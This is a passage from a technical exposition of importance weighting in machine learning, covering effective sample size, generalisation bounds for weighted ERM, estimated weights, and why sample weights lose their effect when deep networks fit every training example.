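No choice of λ can distinguish the last row from the second. P and Q have the same weighted training loss in both rows, and each has the same parameters and therefore the same penalty. The penalised objective ranks them the same way in both rows, so in one row the ranking is wrong. A small amount of outside information can show which row applies. If 80 of the 100 low-weight labels are wrong and an expert re-checks five at random, the chance that all five turn out to be right is about 1 in 5,000.

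### Correct weights remove the weighting error on average

Suppose the classifier h was fixed before anyone saw the sample, and the weights are the true importance weights. Then the weighted loss of h on one training example has expected value L(h), because the densities cancel as Kimura and Hino describe. The average over n examples has the same expected value, so the weighted training loss is an unbiased estimate of the target loss.

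This proof divides the weighted sum by n. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead makes the estimate slightly biased. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the two versions of the weights are close with high probability if the average squared weight is finite.

The proof also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target population has some chance of appearing in the training data. The expected weighted loss counts the loss on any kind that cannot appear as zero. If a fifth of the target lesions are of a kind that the training population lacks, a classifier that is wrong on all of them and right on the rest has a true error of 20% but an expected weighted error of zero.

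Near-failures of overlap also cause trouble. Johansson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes*, study medical records in which doctors chose the treatments and the usual weight is one divided by the patient's chance of receiving the treatment. They point out that small errors in estimating this chance then lead to division by numbers close to zero. If the true chance is 1% and the estimate is 2%, the weight is 50 instead of 100.

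### How many examples the weights leave

Correct weights still increase the sampling error if they are uneven. Suppose 950 examples have weight 1 and 50 have weight 19, so that each group has half of the total weight. The effective sample size is

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² = 1,900² / (950 + 50 × 361) = 190.

The formula, which Brock and Nagler credit to Kish (1992), comes from the variance of a weighted average. If a classifier gets each example wrong independently with probability e, its weighted error has variance e(1 − e) · Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)². The ordinary error on n examples has variance e(1 − e)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula. At a true error of 10%, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.95 points for 1,000 equally weighted examples.

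The calculation is accurate if the examples are independent, the weights don't depend on which examples the classifier gets wrong, and the chance of a mistake is about the same at every weight. The last condition often fails, because the heavily weighted group is usually rare and hard to classify. If the classifier in the example is wrong on 2% of the lightly weighted examples and 18% of the heavily weighted ones, its weighted error is still 10%, but the standard error is 2.7 points. If the two rates are swapped, the standard error is only 1.2 points.

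In SLICE-3D, class balancing gives each of the 393 cancers a weight of about 1,020. The effective sample size falls from 401,059 to about 1,570, roughly four times the number of cancers. Another 100,000 benign images would barely change this, but another 100 cancers would raise it to about 1,970. Even 1,570 may be too high, since the images come from only 1,042 patients and lesions on the same patient tend to look alike. Brock and Nagler give an extreme case in which every example in a small block has the same random error. A block of m examples then contains no more information than a single example, although the formula counts all m.

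A high effective sample size is not evidence that the weights are right. In the example of P and Q, the effective sample size is about 910 out of 1,000 because the weights are nearly equal for most of the data, yet training with these weights can produce a classifier with an error of 40.5%.

### A bound for weighted ERM

ERM chooses its classifier after seeing the sample, so unbiasedness for a fixed classifier isn't enough. Cortes and colleagues therefore bound the error of every classifier in a class at once, much as the 2ε argument does for equal weights. They assume that the importance weights are known exactly and never exceed M, and that losses lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in a class of K satisfies

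L(h) ≤ L_w(h) + 2M·ln(K/δ)/(3n) + √(2·E[w²]·ln(K/δ)/n).

Here L_w(h) is the weighted sum of the training losses divided by n, and E[w²] is the average squared weight over the training population. Importance weights average 1, so E[w²] is 1 plus their variance. For large samples, n/E[w²] is close to the effective sample size, so the square-root term is what we would expect from an unweighted sample of that size. The middle term depends on the largest weight but shrinks faster than the square-root term as n grows.

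To put numbers in, suppose the rare group makes up 5% of the training population and half of the target. Its importance weight is 10 and that of the common group is 0.53, the same ratio of 19 to 1 as before, and E[w²] is 5.26. With 10,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two added terms come to 0.8 and 11.3 percentage points. With equal weights the same formula adds 5.0 points in total. (Hoeffding's inequality gave 2.5 for that case, so the constants here are not the tightest.)

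Both added terms contain ln K, so restricting the class makes them smaller. Cutting it from 10,000 classifiers to 100 lowers the total from about 12 points to 9. The bound has no term for weighting error, because the theorem assumes there is none.

Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that the dependence on E[w²] is not just a product of the method of proof. If the class contains a classifier that is always wrong, and the sample size meets a mild condition, there is at least a small fixed probability that some classifier's weighted loss differs from its true loss by √((E[w²] − 1)/(4n)) or more. This is because the always-wrong classifier has a loss of 1 on every example, so its true loss is 1 and its weighted loss is the average weight in the sample, which strays further from 1 the more the weights vary.

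In *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), Vogel, Achab and colleagues prove a simpler bound in which the whole excess loss scales with the largest weight. This bound is much looser if very large weights are possible but rare. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives a bound that uses the effective sample size of the actual sample and adds a separate term for errors in the estimated weights.

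### Unbounded weights

Importance weights often have no upper limit, even when two populations are almost the same. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, gives the example of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 0.05. The ratio of their densities grows without limit as x increases, so M is infinite and the bound above is useless. In practice this is hardly a problem, because even a case 30 standard deviations from the mean, which no one will ever see, would have a weight of only 4.5. E[w²] is about 1.0025, so weighting barely reduces the effective sample size.

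Cortes and colleagues prove a second theorem for such cases, which requires only that E[w²] is finite. Its error term is proportional to √E[w²] and shrinks like n^(−3/8), up to logarithms, instead of n^(−1/2). Halving the error term therefore takes more than six times as many examples, instead of four times as many. Part of the slowdown comes from a simplification in the proof, and they note that a less readable version of the theorem gives a faster rate.

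If E[w²] is infinite, there is no such guarantee. For two normal distributions, E[w²] is infinite when the standard deviation of the training data is less than about 0.71 times that of the target. Cortes and colleagues tested both sides of this limit on an artificial task in the plane, using weighted ERM with the true weights to choose among straight lines touching a circle. Points inside the circle were positive. The training and target populations were each an even mixture of two normal distributions, and the two populations shared one centre. When the standard deviation of the training data was 0.75 times that of the target, the error fell fairly quickly as the sample grew. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples.

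Another of their examples shows how an unbiased estimate can be too low in almost every sample. The training inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 10. About 69% of the target cases lie more than 4 units from zero, but a training sample of 1,000 has only about a 6% chance of including any case that far out. A classifier that is wrong on every case more than 4 units from zero and right on all the others would have a true error of about 69%, but its weighted training error would be zero in about 94 samples out of 100. In the remaining samples, each mistake gets a weight of at least 275, which brings the average over all samples up to 69%.

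The effective sample size doesn't reliably reveal this problem, because we calculate it from the weights in the sample, and the sample is missing the largest possible weights. The problem is sampling error, so more data would eventually reduce it, but a penalty on the parameters can't supply examples from a region where the sample has none. It can only favour classifiers that behave simply there, which helps if the true relationship is also simple there.

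When the target is further away still, dividing by n can make every classifier look excellent. Suppose both populations have standard deviation 1 and their means are 7 apart. In more than 90% of training samples of 1,000 examples, the average weight is below 0.01, so even a classifier that is always wrong has a weighted loss below 1%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead corrects that loss to 100%. But Cortes and colleagues point out that in this situation the largest weight is greater than all the others combined, so a single example largely decides which classifier ERM picks.

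### Where weights help and where they only add noise

Whether correct weights are worth the loss of precision depends on whether the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true probability of each class for every input. Otherwise, the model is misspecified. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed both cases for covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes.

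*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short argument for the well-specified case. The logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual class. At any input x, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities. Any other probabilities raise it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions, which is never negative. The true parameters therefore minimise the expected loss at every input, and so they also minimise any weighted average over inputs. Weighted and unweighted training converge to the same parameters as the sample grows, but weighting reduces the effective number of examples.

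A misspecified model can't be accurate everywhere, and the weights determine where it is most accurate. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) credits Shimodaira with showing that the density ratio is the best weight for such a model when the sample is large enough.

A model with a single parameter, one probability of cancer for all lesions, shows both effects. Suppose the training set has 950 lesions of type A and 50 of type B, and the target is half A and half B. If the true probability is 20% for both types, the model is well specified. The unweighted estimate then has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points and the weighted one 2.9, so weighting only adds noise. If the true probability is instead 20% for A and 60% for B, the unweighted estimate averages about 22% and the weighted one 40%, which is the best single probability for the target.

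With 1,000 examples, weighting gives the lower mean squared error only if the two true probabilities are more than about 6.5 percentage points apart. With 100,000, the threshold drops to about 0.6 points, because a larger sample reduces variance but not bias. A model with a separate probability for each type is well specified whatever the true probabilities are. In that model the weights cancel out, because each estimate is the share of cancers within one type and all examples of that type have the same weight.

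Shifts that have nothing to do with the label often make the weighted loss needlessly imprecise. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that such a shift changes the weights and can make the loss noisier, even if the weights are exactly right. If the target clinics use another brand of camera, and the brand affects neither the lesions nor how they look in the picture, correct importance weights still favour the few training images taken with that brand.

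Shimodaira's analysis applies to weights that depend on the input alone. Class weights depend on the label, so they change the probabilities being fitted, and even a well-specified model ends up with different parameters. Class balancing is meant to cause this change, but if the class weights are wrong, the parameters will be wrong even when the model is well specified.

### Weights that someone has to estimate

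In most applications nobody knows the true importance weights. Let w₀ be the true weights and ŵ the estimated ones, and let the regret of a classifier be its expected weighted loss minus the lowest in the class. For weights estimated on separate data, van der Laan proves that

regret under w₀ ≤ regret under ŵ + 4c²·‖1 − ŵ/w₀‖².

The last factor is the average squared relative error of the weights over the training population, which has to be below one quarter. The constant c comes from the condition that the variance of the loss differences is at most c times the excess loss. The first term on the right is the sampling error from ordinary ERM theory, and the second bounds the effect of wrong weights. If every weight is off by 10%, the squared relative error is 0.01, and at 20% it is 0.04. The bound can be pessimistic. If every weight is exactly 10% too high, ERM returns the same classifier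 as with the true weights, because the ratios between the weights are right, but the second term is still positive.

Van der Laan also notes that when the weights depend only on the input and the class contains the best possible predictor, the error can enter to the fourth power instead of squared. An error of 10% then contributes 0.0001 instead of 0.01, up to constants. Both this and Shimodaira's result follow from the fact that input weights don't change which predictor is best if the model can be right everywhere.

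Weights are easiest to estimate when the populations differ only in the shares of known groups. Vogel and colleagues assume that the target shares are known and estimate the training shares by counting. They prove that the extra error still shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n when the weights are estimated this way. However, their bound also grows like 1/ε², where ε is a lower limit on the share of every group in the training population. Cancers make up only 0.098% of SLICE-3D, and at that share the theorem starts to apply only at about nine million images. They also state that they did not design the method for classes with almost no training examples. The theorem is probably too pessimistic here, because with 393 cancers the estimated share has a relative standard error of only about 5%.

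The target share is a more serious worry, because the training data contain no information about it, however many images there are. If one lesion in 2,500 at the clinic is malignant, rather than the assumed one in 5,000, the cancers have about half the weight they should.

Without known groups, people have to estimate a density ratio over all possible inputs. A common method trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from unlabelled target inputs and turns its output into a ratio. Jiao and colleagues analyse this method for classification with the logistic loss. Their bound on the excess loss has one term for learning the classifier from n labelled examples and another for learning the weights from m unlabelled ones. The weight term shrinks like

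m^(−β/(2β + d)),

up to logarithms, where d is the number of input dimensions and β measures how smooth the ratio is. With β = 2 and 20 dimensions, the exponent is −1/12, and halving the term takes 4,096 times as many examples. With 2 dimensions the exponent is −1/3, and eight times as many are enough.

Jiao and colleagues therefore compress the inputs first and estimate the weights in the smaller space. This also averages out differences in weight between inputs that compress to the same value, which makes the weighted loss less noisy. The result depends on the strong assumption that the compressed input retains everything about the original that helps predict the label. If it loses some of this information, the chance of each class given the compressed input may differ between the two populations, and then even the true density ratio in the smaller space leaves a weighting error.

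Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, study regression without assuming that the weights are bounded. They penalise the size of the fitted function and cap the estimated weights at a level that rises with the sample size. With the true weights, a suitable λ gives nearly the best possible rate of learning. With estimated weights, their guarantee of the same rate requires far more unlabelled examples than labelled ones. For the least smooth density ratios they allow, the number of unlabelled examples has to grow like the square of the number of labelled ones, so 1,000 labelled examples would need something like a million unlabelled ones. Their method already includes a penalty, so a well-chosen λ does not make up for poorly estimated weights.

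### Weights for data that drift

Sometimes a small weighting error is worth accepting. If a population changes over time, the newest examples describe it best, but there may be too few of them. Brock and Nagler work out this trade-off for a sudden change. Suppose the last 200 examples come from the current population and all earlier ones from an older population. Training gives equal weight to the last s examples and no weight to the rest. For a linear model with squared loss and s of at least 200, their bound on the excess loss has the form

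c/s + C·(1 − 200/s)²,

where c depends on the complexity of the model and C on the size of the change. The bracket is the share of outdated examples. With c = 10 and C = 0.25, using only the 200 current examples gives 0.050. Adding the 22 most recent of the older examples lowers the bound to 0.0475, because a small share of outdated data adds little error when squared. Adding 100 raises it to 0.061, and adding 800 raises it to 0.17.

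Ben-David and colleagues (2010) reach a similar conclusion in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* for training on a mixture of labelled data from two populations. The best weighting of the two depends on how different they are, how many examples each supplies, and how complex the class of classifiers is. So the weights with the smallest weighting error do not always give the best classifier.

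The weights also affect how flexible the model should be. Brock and Nagler let the class of models vary with the weights, since its complexity should match the effective sample size, not the number of rows. If uneven weights reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to 190, a value of λ that suited equal weights is probably too small.

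## Why weights lose their effect when a model fits every training example

Sample weights affect which training errors a classifier makes, so they lose this effect when it fits every example. If one setting of the parameters has zero loss on every example, its weighted training loss is zero for any weights. No other setting can do better, because neither losses nor weights can be negative. As long as no weight is zero, weighting one example 256 times as heavily as another gives exactly the same set of minimisers as weighting them equally.

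A large model usually has many parameter settings that minimise the weighted loss, and they can give different predictions on new cases. Since the weighted loss is the same for all of them, the outcome depends on where training starts, how it takes its steps, which loss it uses and when it stops. Squared loss can reach exactly zero, but logistic loss only approaches it, so training never arrives at a minimiser and the result depends on where the decision boundary goes as the loss shrinks.

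### Two points and one boundary

Take two training examples on a line, a negative one at x = −1 and a positive one at x = +1. The classifier is f(x) = a(x − b), with slope a > 0 and its boundary at b. The exponential loss exp(−z) keeps the algebra short and is almost identical to the logistic loss when z is large. If the positive example has weight w and the negative one has weight 1, the total weighted loss is

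w·exp(−a(1 − b)) + exp(−a(1 + b)).

For a fixed slope, setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives w·exp(ab) = exp(−ab), and so

b = −ln(w) / (2a).

With equal weights, the boundary is halfway between the points. With w = 256, it moves towards the negative point, to −0.92 at a slope of 3, −0.09 at a slope of 30 and −0.009 at a slope of 300.

The weight makes the positive point's signed score larger than the negative point's by ln(w), whatever the slope. The difference is 5.5 for w = 256 and 6.9 for the weight of about 1,020 that balances the classes in SLICE-3D. When both scores are in the hundreds, a difference of that size hardly moves the boundary.

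Training keeps raising the slope a, because the loss at the best boundary is 2√w·exp(−a), which falls as a grows. If gradient descent starts from zero and takes small steps, the slope is soon close to ln(2√w·t), where t is the number of steps times the step size. With w = 256, the slope is 10.4 and the boundary is at −0.27 when t = 1,000. At t = 1,000,000, the slope is 17.3 and the boundary is at −0.16. Reaching a slope of 30 would take until t is about 330 billion. The weight therefore loses its effect on the boundary in the limit, but very slowly. The error rate can stop depending on the weight much sooner, because the weight only changes the predicted class of cases between the boundary and the midpoint, and there may be few of them.

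### The pull towards the largest margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove a general result for linear classifiers. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent on the logistic loss produces parameters of the form

θ(t) = θ̂·log t + ρ(t)

after t steps, where θ̂ points in the direction of the max-margin classifier, the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible. For almost every data set the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. The parameters therefore grow without limit, and their direction tends to that of θ̂. Neither the starting point nor the step size (if it is small enough) affects this limit.

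Training converges to the max-margin classifier because an example's pull on the parameters is roughly proportional to exp(−z), where z is its signed score. Suppose example A is 1 unit from the boundary and example B is 1.5 units away. When the parameter vector has length 10, their signed scores are 10 and 15, and A pulls about 148 times as hard as B. At length 20, it pulls about 22,000 times as hard. A weight of 256 on B makes up for the difference only until the length reaches about 11. As the length keeps growing, only the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, influence the vector's direction.

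*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler reason why the weights lose their effect. Giving an example a whole-number weight is equivalent to including that many copies of it in the training set. The copies all lie at the same point as the original, so they don't change the max-margin classifier.

The direction approaches its limit slowly, with an error of order 1/log t, so halving the error requires squaring the number of steps. The training loss falls much faster, like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues show the consequences in an image network trained on CIFAR10 without regularisation. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its training error fell from 4% to zero and its validation error from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its average validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. As the parameters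 grow, the scores of misclassified images grow too, and each mistake adds more to the loss. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

The tendency persisted with momentum and random mini-batches in their experiments, but Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each parameter, converged to a different classifier on a simple dataset. The theorem covers only linear models and a few special cases of networks. *Position* (2026) describes an extension by Lyu and Li to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li also observed that margins, adjusted for parameter size, kept growing on two image datasets.

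### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

If ordinary deep networks behave like these linear models, the effect of importance weights should fade during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) tested this on images, text and artificial data.

In the main experiment, Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR10 training images of each. They reduced the weight of one class or the other by powers of two, which gave 17 weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs, or 625,000 steps, and repeated every run with nine random starting points. They then measured the share of images the network classified as dogs among test images of cats and dogs, images of the other eight classes, and random noise.

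Early in training, that share closely followed the weights. It then converged, and by the end it had no clear relation to the weights on any of the three kinds of image. Without regularisation, test accuracy was between 80% and 85% for all weightings.

Models with equal shares could still classify individual images differently, so Byrd and Lipton also compared the predictions image by image. For each weighting, they took a majority vote over the nine runs. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the class of a test image, whereas 78% of the runs agreed when only the random start differed. Majority voting removes some of the randomness, which raises the first figure, but the comparison still suggests the weights mattered no more than the random start did.

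If every image clearly shows a cat or a dog, a perfect classifier would also ignore the weights, so the data could explain why weighting had little effect. To test this, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. Labelling a cat image "cat" then adds 0.05 times the dog-class weight to the expected weighted loss, and labelling it "dog" adds 0.95 times the cat-class weight. When the ratio between the class weights is above 19:1, the classifier with the lowest expected weighted loss would put every image in the heavier class. The networks did not do this, even at 256:1. They fitted the noisy labels too, and the weights again had little effect on the share of images assigned to each class.

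The results were similar for cars and trucks, and for networks trained with Adam, which the theory of Soudry and colleagues doesn't cover. In the text experiment, BERT, a pre-trained language model, classified pairs of sentences by whether they had the same meaning. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but under the more extreme weights the shares took more than 100 epochs to settle. The weights may therefore still have a strong effect after the usual training time. In a ten-class experiment where the class frequencies differed at test time, weighting improved accuracy early in training, but the benefit later wore off.

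Unlike reweighting, removing examples had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss did not restore the balance. This fits the argument about minimisers, which requires every weight to be positive. Removing an example gives it weight zero, so the model no longer has to fit it, and if it was a support vector, the max-margin classifier can change.

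Common forms of regularisation differed in whether they brought the weights back:

| Added to training | Effect of the weights after 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Squared penalty on the parameters, λ = 0.001 | partly restored |
| Dropout of half the hidden units | still absent |
| Batch normalisation, in a residual network | present, but gone without it |

A squared penalty stops the parameters from growing indefinitely, but dropout doesn't, and Byrd and Lipton offer this difference as the explanation for the first two rows. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network, but the networks that used it still had large parameters in their final layer, and Byrd and Lipton leave open how it works.

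A small replication by Vo (2025), *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, mostly agrees. With weights of up to 128:1 on cats and dogs, the networks' predictions on the test images converged to half dogs by about epoch 230. The squared penalty again restored some of the weights' effect, and dropout did not. But when Vo made the training set unbalanced, by up to 16:1, the weights didn't correct the predictions, with or without a penalty. Vo used a fixed penalty strength and only three runs per setting, so a stronger penalty might still help. Vo also tested a change in the mix of inputs, but every method scored about 50% on a two-class task even without any shift, so that test provides no evidence about weighting.

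### What the weights still change

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, work out how weights affect the path to the max-margin classifier. For a linear model on separable data, with weights between 1/M and M, they prove that the distance between the current direction and the max-margin direction is at most a constant times

(log n + D + M) / (γ*·log t),

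where γ* is the largest achievable margin. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two ways of distributing weight over the examples: the one that defines the max-margin classifier, which uses only support vectors, and the one chosen for training. The sample weights appear only in the numerator. They can therefore change how long training takes to get within a given distance of the limit, but not the limit itself or the 1/log t rate.

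The bound also suggests that concentrating weight on hard examples, those close to the boundary, should speed up training. Xu and colleagues confirm this on a small artificial data set. The weights that speed up training generally aren't the ones that match the target population.

The weights keep their effect if the model can't separate the data. Suppose a positive example of weight w and a negative example of weight 1 have the same input. No classifier can get both right. The weighted logistic loss is lowest when the score at that input is ln(w), giving the positive class a probability of w/(w + 1). Further training doesn't change this. Xu and colleagues prove the general version by splitting the data into the largest separable part and a remainder. On the remainder, the weights determine a unique, finite solution, which gradient descent approaches at a rate of about (log t)²/t. The separable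 part contributes a direction that doesn't depend on the weights.

Vo compared two models on points arranged in two interlocking half-moons. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight line, still had a boundary that depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs. A small neural network that could separate the half-moons perfectly learned nearly the same boundary for all weights. Whether weights lose their effect therefore depends on both the model and the data. When a large dataset has contradictory labels, weights can still affect even a flexible model.

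Even when a network eventually fits every training example, weights can still help before training converges. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network told the two common classes apart by step 40, separated common from rare classes by step 150, and told the two rare classes apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it improved on all classes together and had learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

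They explain the order with a simplified model, in which the network can give each training example any internal representation and the loss is squared error. The strength of each distinction between classes depends on the number of examples behind it, and the time needed to learn the distinction is inversely proportional to its strength. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the slowest distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the fastest, or 3.2 times as long when R = 10. Weights proportional to one over the square root of the class frequency cut this ratio to 1.13 when R = 10 and keep it below √2 for any R.

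The weighted and unweighted models end at the same solution, so weighting only lengthens the period in which the network has learned the rare classes but hasn't yet finished fitting all the training data. The theory covers only the training data, but in the experiment, accuracy on the rare classes also rose earlier for test images.

### Weights that change during training

Fixed weights lose their effect, and Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that it often makes no difference to adjust them during training either, for instance by raising the weight of whatever the model currently gets wrong. Their analysis covers any method that gives example i a weight q_i at each step, including group DRO, which keeps shifting weight towards the group with the highest loss.

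Their clearest result is for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

η · Σ q_i (y_i − θ·x_i) x_i,

where η is the step size. This is always a combination of the training inputs x₁, …, x_n. The weights change how much of each input goes into the step, but they can't introduce a new direction. The total change since the start is therefore also a combination of the inputs, with n unknown coefficients. Fitting n labels exactly gives n equations. If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, these equations have exactly one solution.

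For example, suppose gradient descent starts from zero and the inputs are (1, 0, 1) with label 1 and (0, 1, 1) with label −1. The parameters must have the form α(1, 0, 1) + β(0, 1, 1). Fitting the labels requires 2α + β = 1 and α + 2β = −1, so α = 1, β = −1 and θ = (1, −1, 0). The parameters (0, −2, 1) also fit both labels, but they aren't a combination of the two inputs, so gradient descent can't reach them under any weighting.

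This argument assumes that the training loss goes to zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that it does if the step size is small enough and every weight converges to a positive value. They checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Plain ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks trained with squared loss, which change so little during training that they behave almost like linear models. For any test input of length at most 1, the outputs of the networks trained with and without weights differ by at most a constant divided by the fourth root of the width. Halving this bound therefore requires a network 16 times as wide. The proof requires a special initialisation of the last layer, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks may not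 behave this way.

For the logistic loss, they prove that linear models tend to the max-margin classifier under the same conditions on the weights. The proof doesn't carry over to wide networks trained without a penalty, because the parameters then grow without limit and the linear approximation breaks down. Xu and colleagues get closer to this case. They show that, for homogeneous networks that can separate the data, the minimiser of the penalised loss attains the largest possible margin as the penalty shrinks to zero, whatever the weights. Byrd and Lipton trained an ordinary network on a logistic loss with no penalty. Neither theorem covers that setting exactly, and the evidence that weights lose their effect there is mainly experimental.

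The title of Zhai and colleagues' paper is also broader than its theorems, which assume that training continues until the model fits every training example. Zhai and colleagues agree that stopping early helps on some easy tasks, but they cite benchmark studies in which reweighting brought no significant gain on realistic problems, even with early stopping.

### Losses with a heavier tail

All the results for classification so far use a loss that falls exponentially as the signed score z grows. Wang and colleagues argue that this exponential decay makes the weights lose their effect, and that a flexible model alone is not enough to cause it. Multiplying exp(−z) by a weight w is the same as reducing z by ln(w), a fixed amount that becomes negligible as z grows. If the loss falls like 1/z instead, multiplying it by w is the same as dividing z by w, which matters as much at z = 1,000 as at z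 = 10.

In the two-point example with the loss 1/z, gradient descent raises the positive point's signed score z at a rate proportional to w/z², and the negative point's at a rate proportional to 1/z². Both scores grow like the cube root of t, and their ratio tends to the cube root of w. For w = 256 this ratio is 6.35, and the boundary settles at −0.73 instead of drifting back to the middle.

Wang and colleagues use a loss with an ordinary shape, such as the logistic one, up to a chosen score and a tail of the form 1/z^α beyond it. For linear models on separable data, they prove that the direction of the parameters tends to the one that minimises

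Σ w_i / z_i^α

among all separating classifiers with parameters of length 1. The weights are still in this formula, so they affect the limit. This fits earlier work by Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, who found that a large family of losses with tails lighter than any polynomial leads to the max-margin classifier, while heavier tails do not.

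A limit that depends on the weights isn't necessarily better, but Wang and colleagues show that it can be. They study two clusters of points, one for each class, in a space with more dimensions than the cube of the number of examples. The positive class is τ times as common as the negative one in the training data, but the two are equally common in the target population. When τ is above a certain threshold, the max-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8. It favours the common class so strongly that it misclassifies at least a quarter of the rare class, which makes up half of the target population.

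Under some of the same conditions, the test error instead tends to zero if the loss has a 1/z tail and each rare example has a weight of about τ³, where τ is the imbalance ratio. For a 10:1 imbalance, that weight is about 1,000, whereas importance weighting would use only 10.

The cube comes from the same calculation as in the two-point example. In so many dimensions the examples hardly interact, so an example of weight w reaches a score z proportional to the cube root of w. Its pull, w/z², is then also proportional to the cube root of w. For the rare class to pull as hard as one τ times larger, its examples therefore need a weight of τ³. In a simulation with 100 examples in a million dimensions, the cubed weights gave the lowest error at every imbalance, while a weight of τ did well only when the imbalance was small. The weights that make the training loss an unbiased estimate of the target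 loss can therefore be wrong for training an interpolating classifier.

Wang and colleagues then tested neural networks on two tasks. The first was telling cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data. The second was telling blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, which they divided into four groups by hair colour and sex. The smallest group had 33 training images. The test sets contained equal numbers of images from each class or group. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs. "Stronger weights" are importance weights raised to the power 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA, and cross-entropy is the logistic loss.

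| Task and loss | No weights | Importance weights | Stronger weights | Importance weights, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% | 62.5% |
| Cats and dogs, polynomial tail | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| CelebA, cross-entropy | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| CelebA, polynomial tail | 78.5% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 84.0% |

In the first three columns, where the networks fitted the whole training set, weights helped only with the polynomial tail, and stronger weights helped more, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the tail of the loss matters in real networks too. But cross-entropy with early stopping did about as well as the best fully trained network on cats and dogs, and better on CelebA. So the experiments don't show that people who are willing to stop early should change the loss.

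Discarding examples from the larger groups also did well on one measure, accuracy on the worst group in CelebA. It reached 72.1%, compared with 53.3% for a tuned polynomial loss and 43.1% for weighted cross-entropy, though its results varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 8.6 points. On cats and dogs, discarding examples gave 58.5%, slightly less than cross-entropy on all the data.

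### A different margin for each class

Another option is to keep the exponential tail and change the scores inside the loss to give rare classes larger margins. The simplest version, often called logit adjustment, subtracts a constant m from the signed scores of a class during training. Once the scores are large, this is almost the same as giving the class a weight of e^m, because exp(−(z − m)) = e^m·exp(−z). Its effect on the boundary should therefore fade in the same way. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) describes gradient descent with logit adjustment as equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy training followed by a shift of the model's intercepts.

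Multiplying the scores of a class by a constant has a lasting effect. If the loss in the two-point example uses half the signed score of the positive point, the ratio of that halved score to the negative point's full score approaches 1 as training continues. The positive point therefore ends up twice as far from the boundary as the negative point, and the boundary settles at −1/3. The vector-scaling loss of Kini and colleagues combines a multiplier with an additive constant, and Zhai and colleagues note that only the multiplier changes the classifier that training converges to. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) describes this loss as a way to overcome the failure of weighting in large models, but its analysis concerns models too small to fit every training example, where ordinary weights still work.

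In practice the additive constant can matter more than its effect in the limit of training suggests. On the unbalanced cats and dogs task, Wang and colleagues got 66.9% with a tuned additive constant alone and only 60.2% with a multiplier alone, even though they trained every network until it fitted all the examples. Fitting every example takes far less training than reaching the limit, so the constant can still affect predictions at that point. The tuned polynomial loss reached 67.3%, and combining the constant and multiplier reached 69.3%. But the combination gave only 58.6% when they searched around the settings Kini and colleagues recommended, so on this task the choice of settings made more difference than the choice between the best methods.

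## How a penalty on the model restores the effect of the weights

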